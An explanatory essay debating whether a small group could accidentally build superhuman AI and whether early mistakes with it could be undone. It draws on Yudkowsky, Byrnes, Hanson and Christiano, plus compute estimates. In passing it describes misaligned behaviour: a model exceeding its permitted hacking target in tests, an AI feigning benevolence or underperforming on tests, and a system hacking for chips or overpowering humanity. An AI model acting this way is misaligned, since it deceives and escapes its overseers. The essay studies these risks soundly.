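# Accidental creation of superhuman AI by small groups, and whether early mistakes with advanced AI can be undone

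## The two claims and the terms they use

Superhuman AI is a system better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. Many writers call it superintelligence. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) also requires that it can act in the physical world, though a system with only the intellectual abilities could probably pay or persuade people to act for it. The strongest models on sale in late 2026 are superhuman only at some tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 41% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

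People who argue for doing safety work early often combine two claims about superhuman AI. One is that a small group, meaning one person or a few dozen, could build it by accident with hardware that anyone can buy or rent without special permission. The other is that the first serious mistake with such a system would be irreversible, meaning that once people noticed it, they could not undo it by any acceptable means.

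### Where the worry began

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines would one day be clever enough to improve themselves, and that each improvement would help them find the next, until they far surpassed human intelligence. He called this an intelligence explosion, and the process is now also called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) took up Good's idea in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper for the Singularity Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wrote that an explosion would speed up as each improvement made AI systems better at finding others, but slow down as the easy improvements ran out. On balance they expected it to be fast, partly because by the time somebody wrote the right software there might be plenty of hardware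 to run many copies of it.

The 2010 paper also suggests that AI is "primarily a software problem", which would take new insight and which faster chips alone would not solve. The small-group claim builds on this idea, because anybody can have an insight, while a chip factory takes a large organisation. The paper does not say that a few people might create superhuman AI by accident, but later writers do. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, describes a scenario in which a small team finds a brain-like method of learning. The 2010 paper comes much closer to the irreversibility claim. It says that an AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers had adequate safety measures, and that an unsafe system might imitate benevolence until it was powerful.

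Both claims thus lean on the same picture of a sudden jump, which is probably why they so often appear together.

### Why the claims come apart

The first claim is about who could build superhuman AI, and the second is about whether early mistakes with advanced AI can be undone. Either claim can be true without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The first serious mistake is final | People can undo the mistake |
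|---|---|---|
| **A small group could do it by accident** | An error by almost anyone could be the last, and nobody would know where to look for it | Accidents may start anywhere, but people can contain them and learn |
| **Only a large project could do it** | Everyone's future depends on a few known companies or states | AI resembles aviation: known operators, and rules that improve after each crash |

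Suppose that a small group could create superhuman AI by accident and that early mistakes with advanced AI can be undone. A few hobbyists find a cheap method and end up with a superhuman system on rented chips. It empties some bank accounts and disables a hospital network before someone traces the machine and cuts the power. The harm is serious, but people recover from it.

Suppose that only a project with tens of billions of dollars can build superhuman AI. One such project does so deliberately and in public view, but fails at alignment, the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour what its makers intend. The system gains a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it could overpower humanity if it tried, and it tries. The argument that alignment must succeed on the first critical try is about this moment, because failure then leaves no second try. The strength of that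 argument does not depend on the size of the group that built the system.

The likelihoods of the two claims affect each other somewhat. If superhuman AI is cheap to build, many groups will try, and the chance that one of them makes a fatal error rises with the number of attempts. But if one small group can find a method, others can probably find it soon afterwards, and a system surrounded by others nearly as capable may never get far enough ahead to overpower everyone. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how quickly the first system could improve itself. Either way, an argument that needs both claims is no stronger than the less likely one. Someone who gives the small-group claim a 10% chance and the irreversibility claim 60% cannot consistently give more than 10% to both together.

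The irreversibility claim is about an error that is both grave and permanent, and an error can be one without the other. An explosion at a chemical plant may kill hundreds of people and still leave the rest of the industry free to change its practices. A company that publishes a model's files for download cannot recall the copies, even if the model is harmless. Societies usually cope with new technology by letting people innovate and dealing with problems as they arise. Nielsen thinks this approach will work well for AI in the short term but become much harder to defend later. People who hold the irreversibility claim believe the approach fails at the first grave error.

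### Three meanings of "accident"

"By accident" can describe three quite different situations, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

The builders may not have intended to make anything so capable. For example, they may have wanted a better coding assistant and found that their method worked far better than expected. A case that Nielsen mentions is a small parallel from biology. In the 2000s, researchers accidentally engineered a variant of the mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. They weren't looking for such a virus, but the deaths were obvious and they understood what they had made.

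Or the builders may not know what they have made. Their tests may have been too easy or may not have covered a new ability, or the system may have done badly on purpose. This can happen even to people who were trying to build superhuman AI and believe they haven't succeeded.

Or they may have intended and recognised the capability but misjudged how the system would behave. Current models provide mild examples. OpenAI deliberately built GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, as a product. In a later test of how models respond to a difficult or impossible hacking task, Sol went beyond the target it had permission to attack 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards. OpenAI reports 0% for Astra on the same test. It says an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, informed the test's design.

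The small-group claim is about capability that a group creates unintentionally. It is most alarming when the group also doesn't recognise the capability, because it will then take no precautions. The usual worry about large companies is that they misjudge how their models will behave. A badly behaved model at OpenAI is therefore some evidence about how well skilled builders predict their systems' behaviour, but almost no evidence about whether hobbyists could build a superhuman system.

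Deliberate harm falls outside all of these, but it is close to the centre of Nielsen's concern. In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent system to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. He holds that the fundamental danger is the power such systems would confer, and that whether a system escapes control matters less than most of the debate assumes. The example also bears on irreversibility, because even though the system does what its user asks at every step, nobody could afterwards withdraw the virus or the knowledge of how to make it.

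### Training a model and running one

A language model is a very large set of numbers, known as weights or parameters, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training finds good values for the weights. In outline:

1. The computer takes a passage of text, cut into word-fragments called tokens, and multiplies and adds its way through the weights to a prediction of the next token.
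2. It compares the prediction with the token that really came next.
3. It works backwards through the calculation to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.
4. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

Developers then train the model further on worked examples and on tasks that a program can score. Running the finished model uses only the prediction step. The weights stay fixed while the computer repeatedly produces one token and appends it to the text.

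Training a model takes far more computation than using it to produce an answer. Bhatia (2026) explains in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, that the computation needed for training depends roughly on the size of the model and the amount of data. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the model during training takes about four more. A common rule of thumb is therefore 6 × weights × tokens for training, and 2 × weights for each token when running the model. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10^24 operations (a 6 followed by 24 zeros). An answer of 1,000 tokens, or some 750 words, would take about 2 × 10^14, so the training run would use as much computation as about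 30 billion such answers.

Prices for a single use are also low. OpenAI charges $50 per million tokens that GPT-6 Astra produces, so a 1,000-token answer from one of the most capable models in the world costs a customer five cents. Long chains of reasoning multiply that, and a company with a billion users may well spend more on running a model than it spent on training it, but each use still costs little. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

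People who could never afford to train a model can therefore run one if they can get its weights, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Whoever trained the model already owns or rents enough hardware to run many copies of it. If the model in the example took 100 days to train, the same chips could then produce around 3.5 million tokens a second, counting only the limit on arithmetic. Memory limits would lower that figure but still allow thousands of copies to work at once. This is a modern form of the hardware glut described in the 2010 paper, and it is one reason to expect that the first superhuman system, if it comes out of a large training run, will run on many machines.

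### Eight chips for a year

The usual unit for this work is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model. By convention it covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, as Epoch AI points out in an analysis of OpenAI's models. Those experiments can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but probably more compute in total, and it put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A group that copies a known method can skip most of those experiments, unlike one that has to discover the method.

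Figures like 10^27 mean little without something to hold them against, and a single machine with eight H100 chips makes a good yardstick. The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers; on the more precise 16-bit numbers common in training it manages about half that, or roughly 10^15. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of the rated speed is a reasonable assumption. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. Hence

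8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 FLOP a year.

Epoch AI classes 10^23 FLOP as well below the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models of the day. How far below can be read from Bhatia's estimates for OpenAI's models, converted here into time on the eight chips:

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | an hour and a half |
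| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | 18 days |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 26 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | nearly 10,000 years |

The companies do not publish these numbers, so all of them are outside estimates and could be off by a fair margin. Epoch AI's summary lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and does not mention Astra. Based on the two sources, the largest runs equal somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 years of the yardstick. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

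Companies close the gap by using huge numbers of chips. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. At the same 40%, it could complete a run of Astra's size in six weeks. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site in December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month.

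A small group could get more than the eight chips used here as a unit of measurement. With enough money, a few people could rent a thousand H100s for a year, which would give them a little over 10^25 FLOP. That is about half the compute used to train GPT-4 and an eightieth of that used to train Astra.

These figures assume present methods. Better algorithms and better data reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI's newsletter defines effective compute as the gain in efficiency multiplied by the training compute actually spent, so with a method ten times as efficient, 10^26 FLOP would achieve what now takes 10^27. Training Astra in one year on eight chips would require a gain of about ten thousandfold. Nobody knows whether superhuman AI would take more or less compute than Astra with present methods, and the dispute over small groups is largely about whether a single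 insight could produce an efficiency gain that large.

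## The case that a small group could do it

People who take the small-group claim seriously think that present methods waste most of the computation they use. They believe there is a far more efficient way to build a thinking machine that nobody has found yet, and that whoever finds it will need very little hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this when AI was still a minor field. Steven Byrnes has defended a different version since language models came to dominate AI.

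### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's fullest early statement of this case is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky suggests asking how much a researcher needs to understand to build AI, rather than how much hardware it requires, and he thinks the answer falls as hardware improves. His extreme example is natural selection, which produced intelligence with no understanding, through enormous trial and error. A builder with a thorough theory of thinking might manage with a modest computer, while one with a vague theory could combine half-understood methods and run them at great scale. Yudkowsky jokingly adapted Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, into a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which "the minimum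 IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months. Faster chips make AI easier to build, but they don't make it easier to build safely.

A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are made in large, conspicuous plants. The raw material for AI is ordinary computers, which were already in phones and dishwashers by 2008, so Yudkowsky thought only "missing knowledge" kept the world out of danger. He asked readers to imagine a world where cars and ships everywhere ran on uranium, in lumps just too small to sustain a chain reaction, before any physicist had thought of chain reactions.

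Eliezer Yudkowsky still held this view in 2016, when the science writer John Horgan interviewed him for *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world. He said he might gather AI researchers on an island, where they could work without publishing, but he could think of no reasonable law that would delay AI for very long on a planet where computers were everywhere.

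Cheap hardware explains how a few people could build such a system. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to explain how they could do it unintentionally. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in a Chicago squash court in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. In such a pile, each fission causes an average of *k* further fissions, so activity dies away if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its radiation then doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons emerge several seconds late. Without that delay, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

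For an AI that improves itself, *k* is the average number of further improvements each one leads to. At *k* = 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all, because 1/(1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,700, and then progress stops. At *k* = 1.0006 there is no such limit, and the number of improvements in each round doubles after about 1,200 rounds and is 400 times as large after 10,000. Fermi's crew had added material slowly and steadily, and Yudkowsky concludes that AI researchers making similarly steady progress could also get a sudden result.

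The pile is good evidence that thresholds like this exist, but its builders crossed this one on purpose. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. As he drew out the last control rod in stages, the radiation rose and levelled off each time, and he could predict each level. In general, a rising *k* is noticeable before it reaches 1, because the total effect of one improvement grows from 10 at *k* = 0.9 to 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a retelling on the website of Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, stresses that the team knew about the delayed neutrons and deliberately stopped short of the point where the reaction would no longer depend on them. An accident would require builders with neither Fermi's theory nor his instruments. Yudkowsky believes that AI researchers are in that position. He told Horgan that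 nobody has a graph of progress towards the threshold for strong self-improvement or knows where that threshold is.

He was also less sure about small groups than the uranium image suggests. In the 2008 chapter he doubts that AI will be easy to build when it is first built, because someone trying extremely hard will succeed as soon as extreme effort is enough. Determined, well-funded builders would then normally succeed before casual ones. To come first, a small group would need an insight that the large projects lack.

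### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes thinks there is such an insight, and that large projects are looking in the wrong place. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) he defends a scenario he calls "brain in a box in a basement". People can start a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, but he believes language models will never do this without human help, because they lack what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". In his view, AI companies make up for the missing core with huge amounts of computation and engineering. He guesses that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead see language models as being on a smooth path to superhuman AI.

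Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes takes this to be a single general learning method that starts from random settings and handles vision, language, planning and much else. The instructions for growing a brain must fit into the human genome, which has about 3 billion letters, or about 750 megabytes of data. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, which had little to do with life on the African savannah. Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2008, that a small increase in hardware can support a large gain in ability, because the human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

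The brain proves that an efficient learner with human abilities is physically possible. It is weaker evidence that people could find the method easily or make it work quickly. A critical commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that the core of a modern language model would also fit into a guide of about 30 pages, and that getting from there to today's models still took years of research.

Billions of people invented farming, science and rockets over thousands of years, and they could talk to each other and write things down. A machine that learned as well as one person would still fall short of superhuman AI. Byrnes lists several ways to go further: more neurons, higher speed, stronger curiosity, and copies that pool what they learn. All are plausible, but adding neurons, speed or copies also takes more computation.

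Yudkowsky, by contrast, told Horgan that he didn't expect the first strong AI to come from neuroscience, just as one wouldn't expect the first aeroplanes to look like birds. Both men think something compact is missing, but for different reasons.

### How much computation a lifetime takes

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. But he says in a footnote that he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, which he thinks might train it from random settings to adult ability in a couple of weeks. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, that training would use 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about the same as Bhatia's estimate for GPT-2 in 2019.

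The brain itself offers a rough check on this. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith published a long report on how much computation it would take to match what a brain does, and Byrnes works through one of its methods in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second in all. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. Carlsmith's central estimate was 10^15. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a person who has lived that long has used

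10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

That is ten years on the eight-chip machine. A thousand rented H100s would do it in a month, for about $1.4 million if each chip costs $2 an hour. The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain:

| Estimate for the brain | FLOP per second | Thirty years (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^13 | 10^22 | five weeks |
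| Byrnes | 10^14 | 10^23 | a year |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10^15 | 10^24 | ten years |
| High end of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 10^26 | a thousand years |

Byrnes's figure is lower partly because he prefers the smaller count of synapses and the slower rate of signalling. He also thinks one FLOP per signal is enough, since a synapse may be doing little more than simple logic, and he argues that a computer needn't imitate nerve cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which takes vastly less work than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. He thinks the difference for the brain might be a factor of 100, though he says he gives that number without justification. He therefore regards 10^14 FLOP a second as a very conservative upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card at the time, can do 8.3 × 10^13.

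In 2023 Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after researchers learned how to build one. Judging by how people learn, training such an AI would also take little computation. By the time someone is a competent engineer at 20, their brain has done about 20 times the computation it will do in the following year. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, put the same ratio at several hundred million for AI systems like today's language models. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference, except that the algorithms are different.

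Even Carlsmith's central figure is less than half of Bhatia's estimate for GPT-3.5 and about a thousandth of the one for GPT-6 Astra. If the brain's method were known, the cost of one training run would not stop a small group. Large companies have had enough hardware for a brain's lifetime of computation since at least 2022 but still haven't matched the brain's efficiency, which fits the view that they lack knowledge rather than hardware.

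The thirty-year figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain's design. Some people compare a newborn's brain to a program that has been trained over millions of lifetimes. Byrnes accepts that some fine-tuning is inborn, for example in how the network is wired, but he thinks a small team could reproduce it by trial and error. A thousand full-length trials at 10^24 FLOP each would take 10^27 FLOP, as much as training Astra. Smaller and shorter trials would take far less, but nobody knows whether they would be enough to tell a good design from a bad one, because nobody has the algorithm. There are dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and Byrnes himself says that they all disagree and that none has produced more than toy simulations.

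He also sees other ways he could be wrong. He thinks the likeliest is that researchers will miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with brute force, raising the hardware needed a thousandfold or more. He says this is happening with language models now. In 2023 he estimated that an adult brain stored at most about 10 gigabytes of information, but he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is supposed to have memorised at least 9,000 books. The new limit is several times what an RTX 4090 graphics card holds, but he kept his overall odds the same. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, thought that training would take about a thousand graphics cards because of memory requirements. A small group with money could still obtain that many.

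A small group's shortage of hardware would be greater after training. At 40% of their rated speed, eight H100s can do 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP a second, enough to run three human-speed minds on Carlsmith's central estimate, or 32 on Byrnes's. But Byrnes pictures superhuman AI as a million sped-up copies of von Neumann. At his figure of 10^14 FLOP a second per copy, they would need about 250,000 H100s just to think at human speed, which is more than a third of the computing power of Anthropic's site in Indiana. A group in a basement could perhaps train such a system, but the system would have to get most of its hardware elsewhere. Byrnes expects that it could do so by outbidding other customers for chips or by hacking into them, and that each new batch would help it get the next. His scenario therefore also depends on how well other people secure their computers.

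### From obscurity to superhuman AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that once a brain-like AI first does something impressive, reaching superhuman AI will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By Byrnes's account, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which language models automate AI research, assumes that crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. His estimate excludes the work needed to get the first impressive result, and he expects that work to be long and hard.

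Byrnes argues that language models learn mostly by imitating human writing, which gives them a great deal of human knowledge early on but makes it hard for them to get beyond it. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, much as children without a full language invented Nicaraguan Sign Language. For a long time it would seem useless, because language models would be better at everything people wanted. By the time it could hold a conversation and do original intellectual work, it would already have overcome every obstacle to superhuman ability that he can think of.

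He compares this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more. According to the critical reply, a closely related program, AlphaGo Zero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run.

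The same reply points out that Go and chess programs as a whole took many years to get through that range, and that imitating human players produced strong programs along the way. Developers would probably take a similar approach with a promising brain-like method, combining it with language models to get useful results sooner. People would then notice it earlier, and it would improve more gradually. Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck were slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be. Researchers stuck on a detail could also look for the answer in the 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already written. His inability to name a bottleneck is only weak evidence that there isn't one, since most delays in building new technology come from problems nobody listed beforehand.

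If he is right about the labour, the move from "seemingly irrelevant" to superhuman should be fairly quick. He expects it to take two years at most, and it could take almost no time if a single training run starts below both thresholds and ends above them, perhaps within the same week. He doesn't think the developers would have released anything by then. Earlier versions would be too weak to sell, costs would be so low that nobody would need the revenue, and engineers' time would be better spent improving the current version than preparing it for customers. The system might become superhuman while its makers were still testing it, so outsiders would get no warning from a product, sales figures or a new data centre.

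Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, Byrnes's does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at nearly everything else, and the critical stage will already be over.

The researchers he describes are deliberately looking for a better kind of AI, mostly by experimenting with toy models and publishing the results, but they don't foresee how far the next experiment will take them. He calls them sincere but mistaken about the safety of their work. Accidents in a looser sense would become possible later, because he expects tens of thousands of people or organisations to be able to use the method once it was known.

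Byrnes calls most of these numbers guesses, and they are closely linked. A simple method that learns efficiently would probably need little hardware and little further work, so multiplying the odds of each step as if they were independent would make his scenario look less likely than it is. If no such method exists, almost every step fails.

### "Someone would have found it already"

One objection is that AI companies have spent enormous sums looking for better methods, so somebody should already have found a vastly better one if it existed. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve fairly smoothly. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in technologies with obvious profits, but he gives as counterexamples wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bats that became famous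 in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

The suitcases and bats show that people can overlook a simple improvement when hardly anyone is looking for it, but many people are looking for improvements in AI. The chain reaction is a better parallel. Physicists had to understand the nucleus first, and Byrnes suggests that some missing piece of understanding may be holding up AI in the same way. But other groups can usually build on the same understanding, so the first to succeed might have rivals close behind.

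A stronger version of the objection accepts that the brain-like method exists. According to the critical reply, researchers will first have an inefficient version of it, which will already be powerful with enough chips. Somebody with a huge cluster should therefore be able to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train superhuman AI on a gaming card. By the time a small group succeeded, large projects would already have changed the world.

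In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argued that a university group or a start-up could well be the first to find the method, because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. The group might then continue with the hardware it had, since making the method run well on thousands of chips and persuading investors to pay for them would be a project in itself. If the unfinished version clearly learns better than other methods for its size, the group will probably get money and chips within months. Its discoverers may be left to work on it alone if it doesn't look promising.

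### After the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes also gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof would long have earned a million-dollar prize and lasting fame, but nobody had found one. He guessed that the problem was simply hard, and said that billions of dollars from companies might not have been enough to prove it. But he said a hard problem doesn't necessarily have a complicated proof, since many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them.

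On 20 November 2026, seventeen months after Byrnes published his essay, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in an easier area of mathematics and moving to one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

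The example still supports Byrnes's main point. Generations of very able people missed a proof that was there to be found for 167 years, so not having found a better learning method yet is only modest evidence that there isn't one.

It gives less support to his hope that the hard problem has a simple answer. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that when Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, it grew to more than 250,000 pages. A short proof may still exist, but the first one found was not short. If the first form of the missing learning method that researchers find is also sprawling and inefficient, the people with the most hardware will be best placed to use it.

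The way the proof was found is also mixed evidence about what small groups can do. One mathematician led the work, but he had help from a model that only a very large company could have trained. Small groups can rent models like that to look for new learning methods, but the companies can do the same with many more copies and before anyone else has access.

Byrnes expected language models to be useful in that search, but only in the way that programming libraries or search engines are. A crucial suggestion in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes well beyond that. Williams reports another success on the same day, when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams adds that their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

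Neither result settles Byrnes's larger prediction that language models will never reach superhuman AI, "not soon, not ever", whatever anyone adds to them. He doesn't argue for it in the essay, and says only that people will probably find out quite soon. A computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check a business plan that way, so a model might be brilliant at mathematics and still be unable to run a company. The claim that a small group will be first depends heavily on this prediction. If it is wrong, the first superhuman AI will probably come from one of the largest training runs. The claim would also be weaker if language models discovered the brain-like method themselves, because that would probably happen inside the companies that have the most of them at work. Byrnes replies that he isn't sure it matters to him who makes the discovery, because the danger he worries about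 begins afterwards.

In 2025 he thought the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away. On that schedule, a small group could build superhuman AI first only if language models failed to reach it for years. But within a year and a half of his forecast, language models were helping to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations.

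## The case that superhuman AI takes industrial scale

There may be a better route to superhuman AI than language models, and a small group may be the first to think of it. Skeptics of the small-group claim can accept this and still doubt that the group could turn its idea into a superhuman system before larger groups noticed it, copied it and overtook them.

### Thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson raised this doubt with Yudkowsky in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, which makes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. His plan was close to recursive self-improvement, with people doing the thinking. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email, decades before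 most people had heard of them.

Engelbart's team was probably better placed than any other small team to pull away from the rest of the world. But its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have changed much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

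In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds with cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised themselves there, and nobody understands in depth why it works so well. Yet nobody worries that a theorist will discover the mathematics of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to rule the world. A city works because people got many details right, and those details have to fit together. He expects the same of minds.

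Hanson called a system's basic design its architecture, and he called the many smaller things in it, including what it has learned, its content. Developers can share, sell and copy content. If ability comes mostly from content, the whole industry may improve very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Hanson thought past trends pointed to a shift, some time in the next century, to economic growth a hundred to a thousand times faster than today's, but he disputed that all this could happen inside one project.

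Hanson also considered a project that finds twenty deep insights in a row, each of which doubles its system's effectiveness and so helps it find the next. Together they multiply its effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million, which Hanson thought nowhere near enough to take over the world. The world has roughly 10^10 people, so a system that starts at the level of one person would need about 33 doublings to match them all. Copying could supply many of these without any insight, since going from one copy to a million takes twenty doublings, but the copies would need chips that a small group doesn't have.

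Yudkowsky answered that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, which comes mostly from deep insights. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, but nobody can teach a chimpanzee 95% of what a person can learn. He also thought it would be hard to transfer learning between AI systems with different designs, so one system could get far ahead of the others.

Neither man foresaw how AI would develop. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, and dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models have come far closer to human-level intelligence than Cyc ever did, largely by learning from raw text. Yudkowsky said he was emphatically not using neural networks. But on the point that matters for small groups, events have so far favoured Hanson. Language models need enormous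 amounts of content, the leading companies use similar architectures, and several sell models of similar strength. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as an improvement on GPT-3 in many little things rather than a few big ones.

Hanson had put the point more sharply ten years before the debate, in a mailing list post that Yudkowsky (1998) quotes in *Re: Singularity*. If half a dozen big insights produced most of the progress in AI, he wrote, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. As he would have expected, this isn't true of language models, since someone who read the 30-page guide mentioned earlier still couldn't build GPT-6 Astra. But this test can only cover insights that people already have, and Byrnes thinks the important ones are still undiscovered.

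*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, an essay on Yudkowsky's views, calls it puzzling that he expected a small organisation to have a good chance of beating Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. It quotes his remark from a 2011 debate with Hanson that when governments try to develop AI, nothing happens, though he allowed that this might change. That was a reasonable observation in 2011, when no large organisation was making much visible progress, but large companies have since built all the strongest models.

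### The slightly worse version

Hanson's argument is about where ability comes from, while Paul Christiano, the safety researcher whose doubts Byrnes tried to answer, starts from the order in which inventions arrive. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thinks a continuous acceleration spread across many people is more likely than a breakthrough within a small group.

It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something, so somebody will build a slightly weaker AI before an extremely capable one. The weaker AI will still be capable enough to transform the economy and give its owners almost as much military power as the stronger one would. By the time anyone builds the stronger system, other people will have seen the weaker one, invested in it and tried to improve it. Christiano expects this intermediate stage to last for years.

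Christiano has turned this into a testable prediction. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, while doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth. A basement project that took over a world still growing at 3% would prove him wrong. Christiano, the best-known defender of the gradual view, still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

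The argument is clearest if superhuman AI is expensive. If it costs $100 billion, several companies will probably spend $10 billion first, because a model at that price is already worth having. A small group can't afford either. But the same reasoning applies to a cheap method, which should first appear in a clumsier form, as the critical reply to Byrnes pointed out. So the argument gives more reason to doubt that superhuman AI will arrive by surprise than to doubt that it could be cheap.

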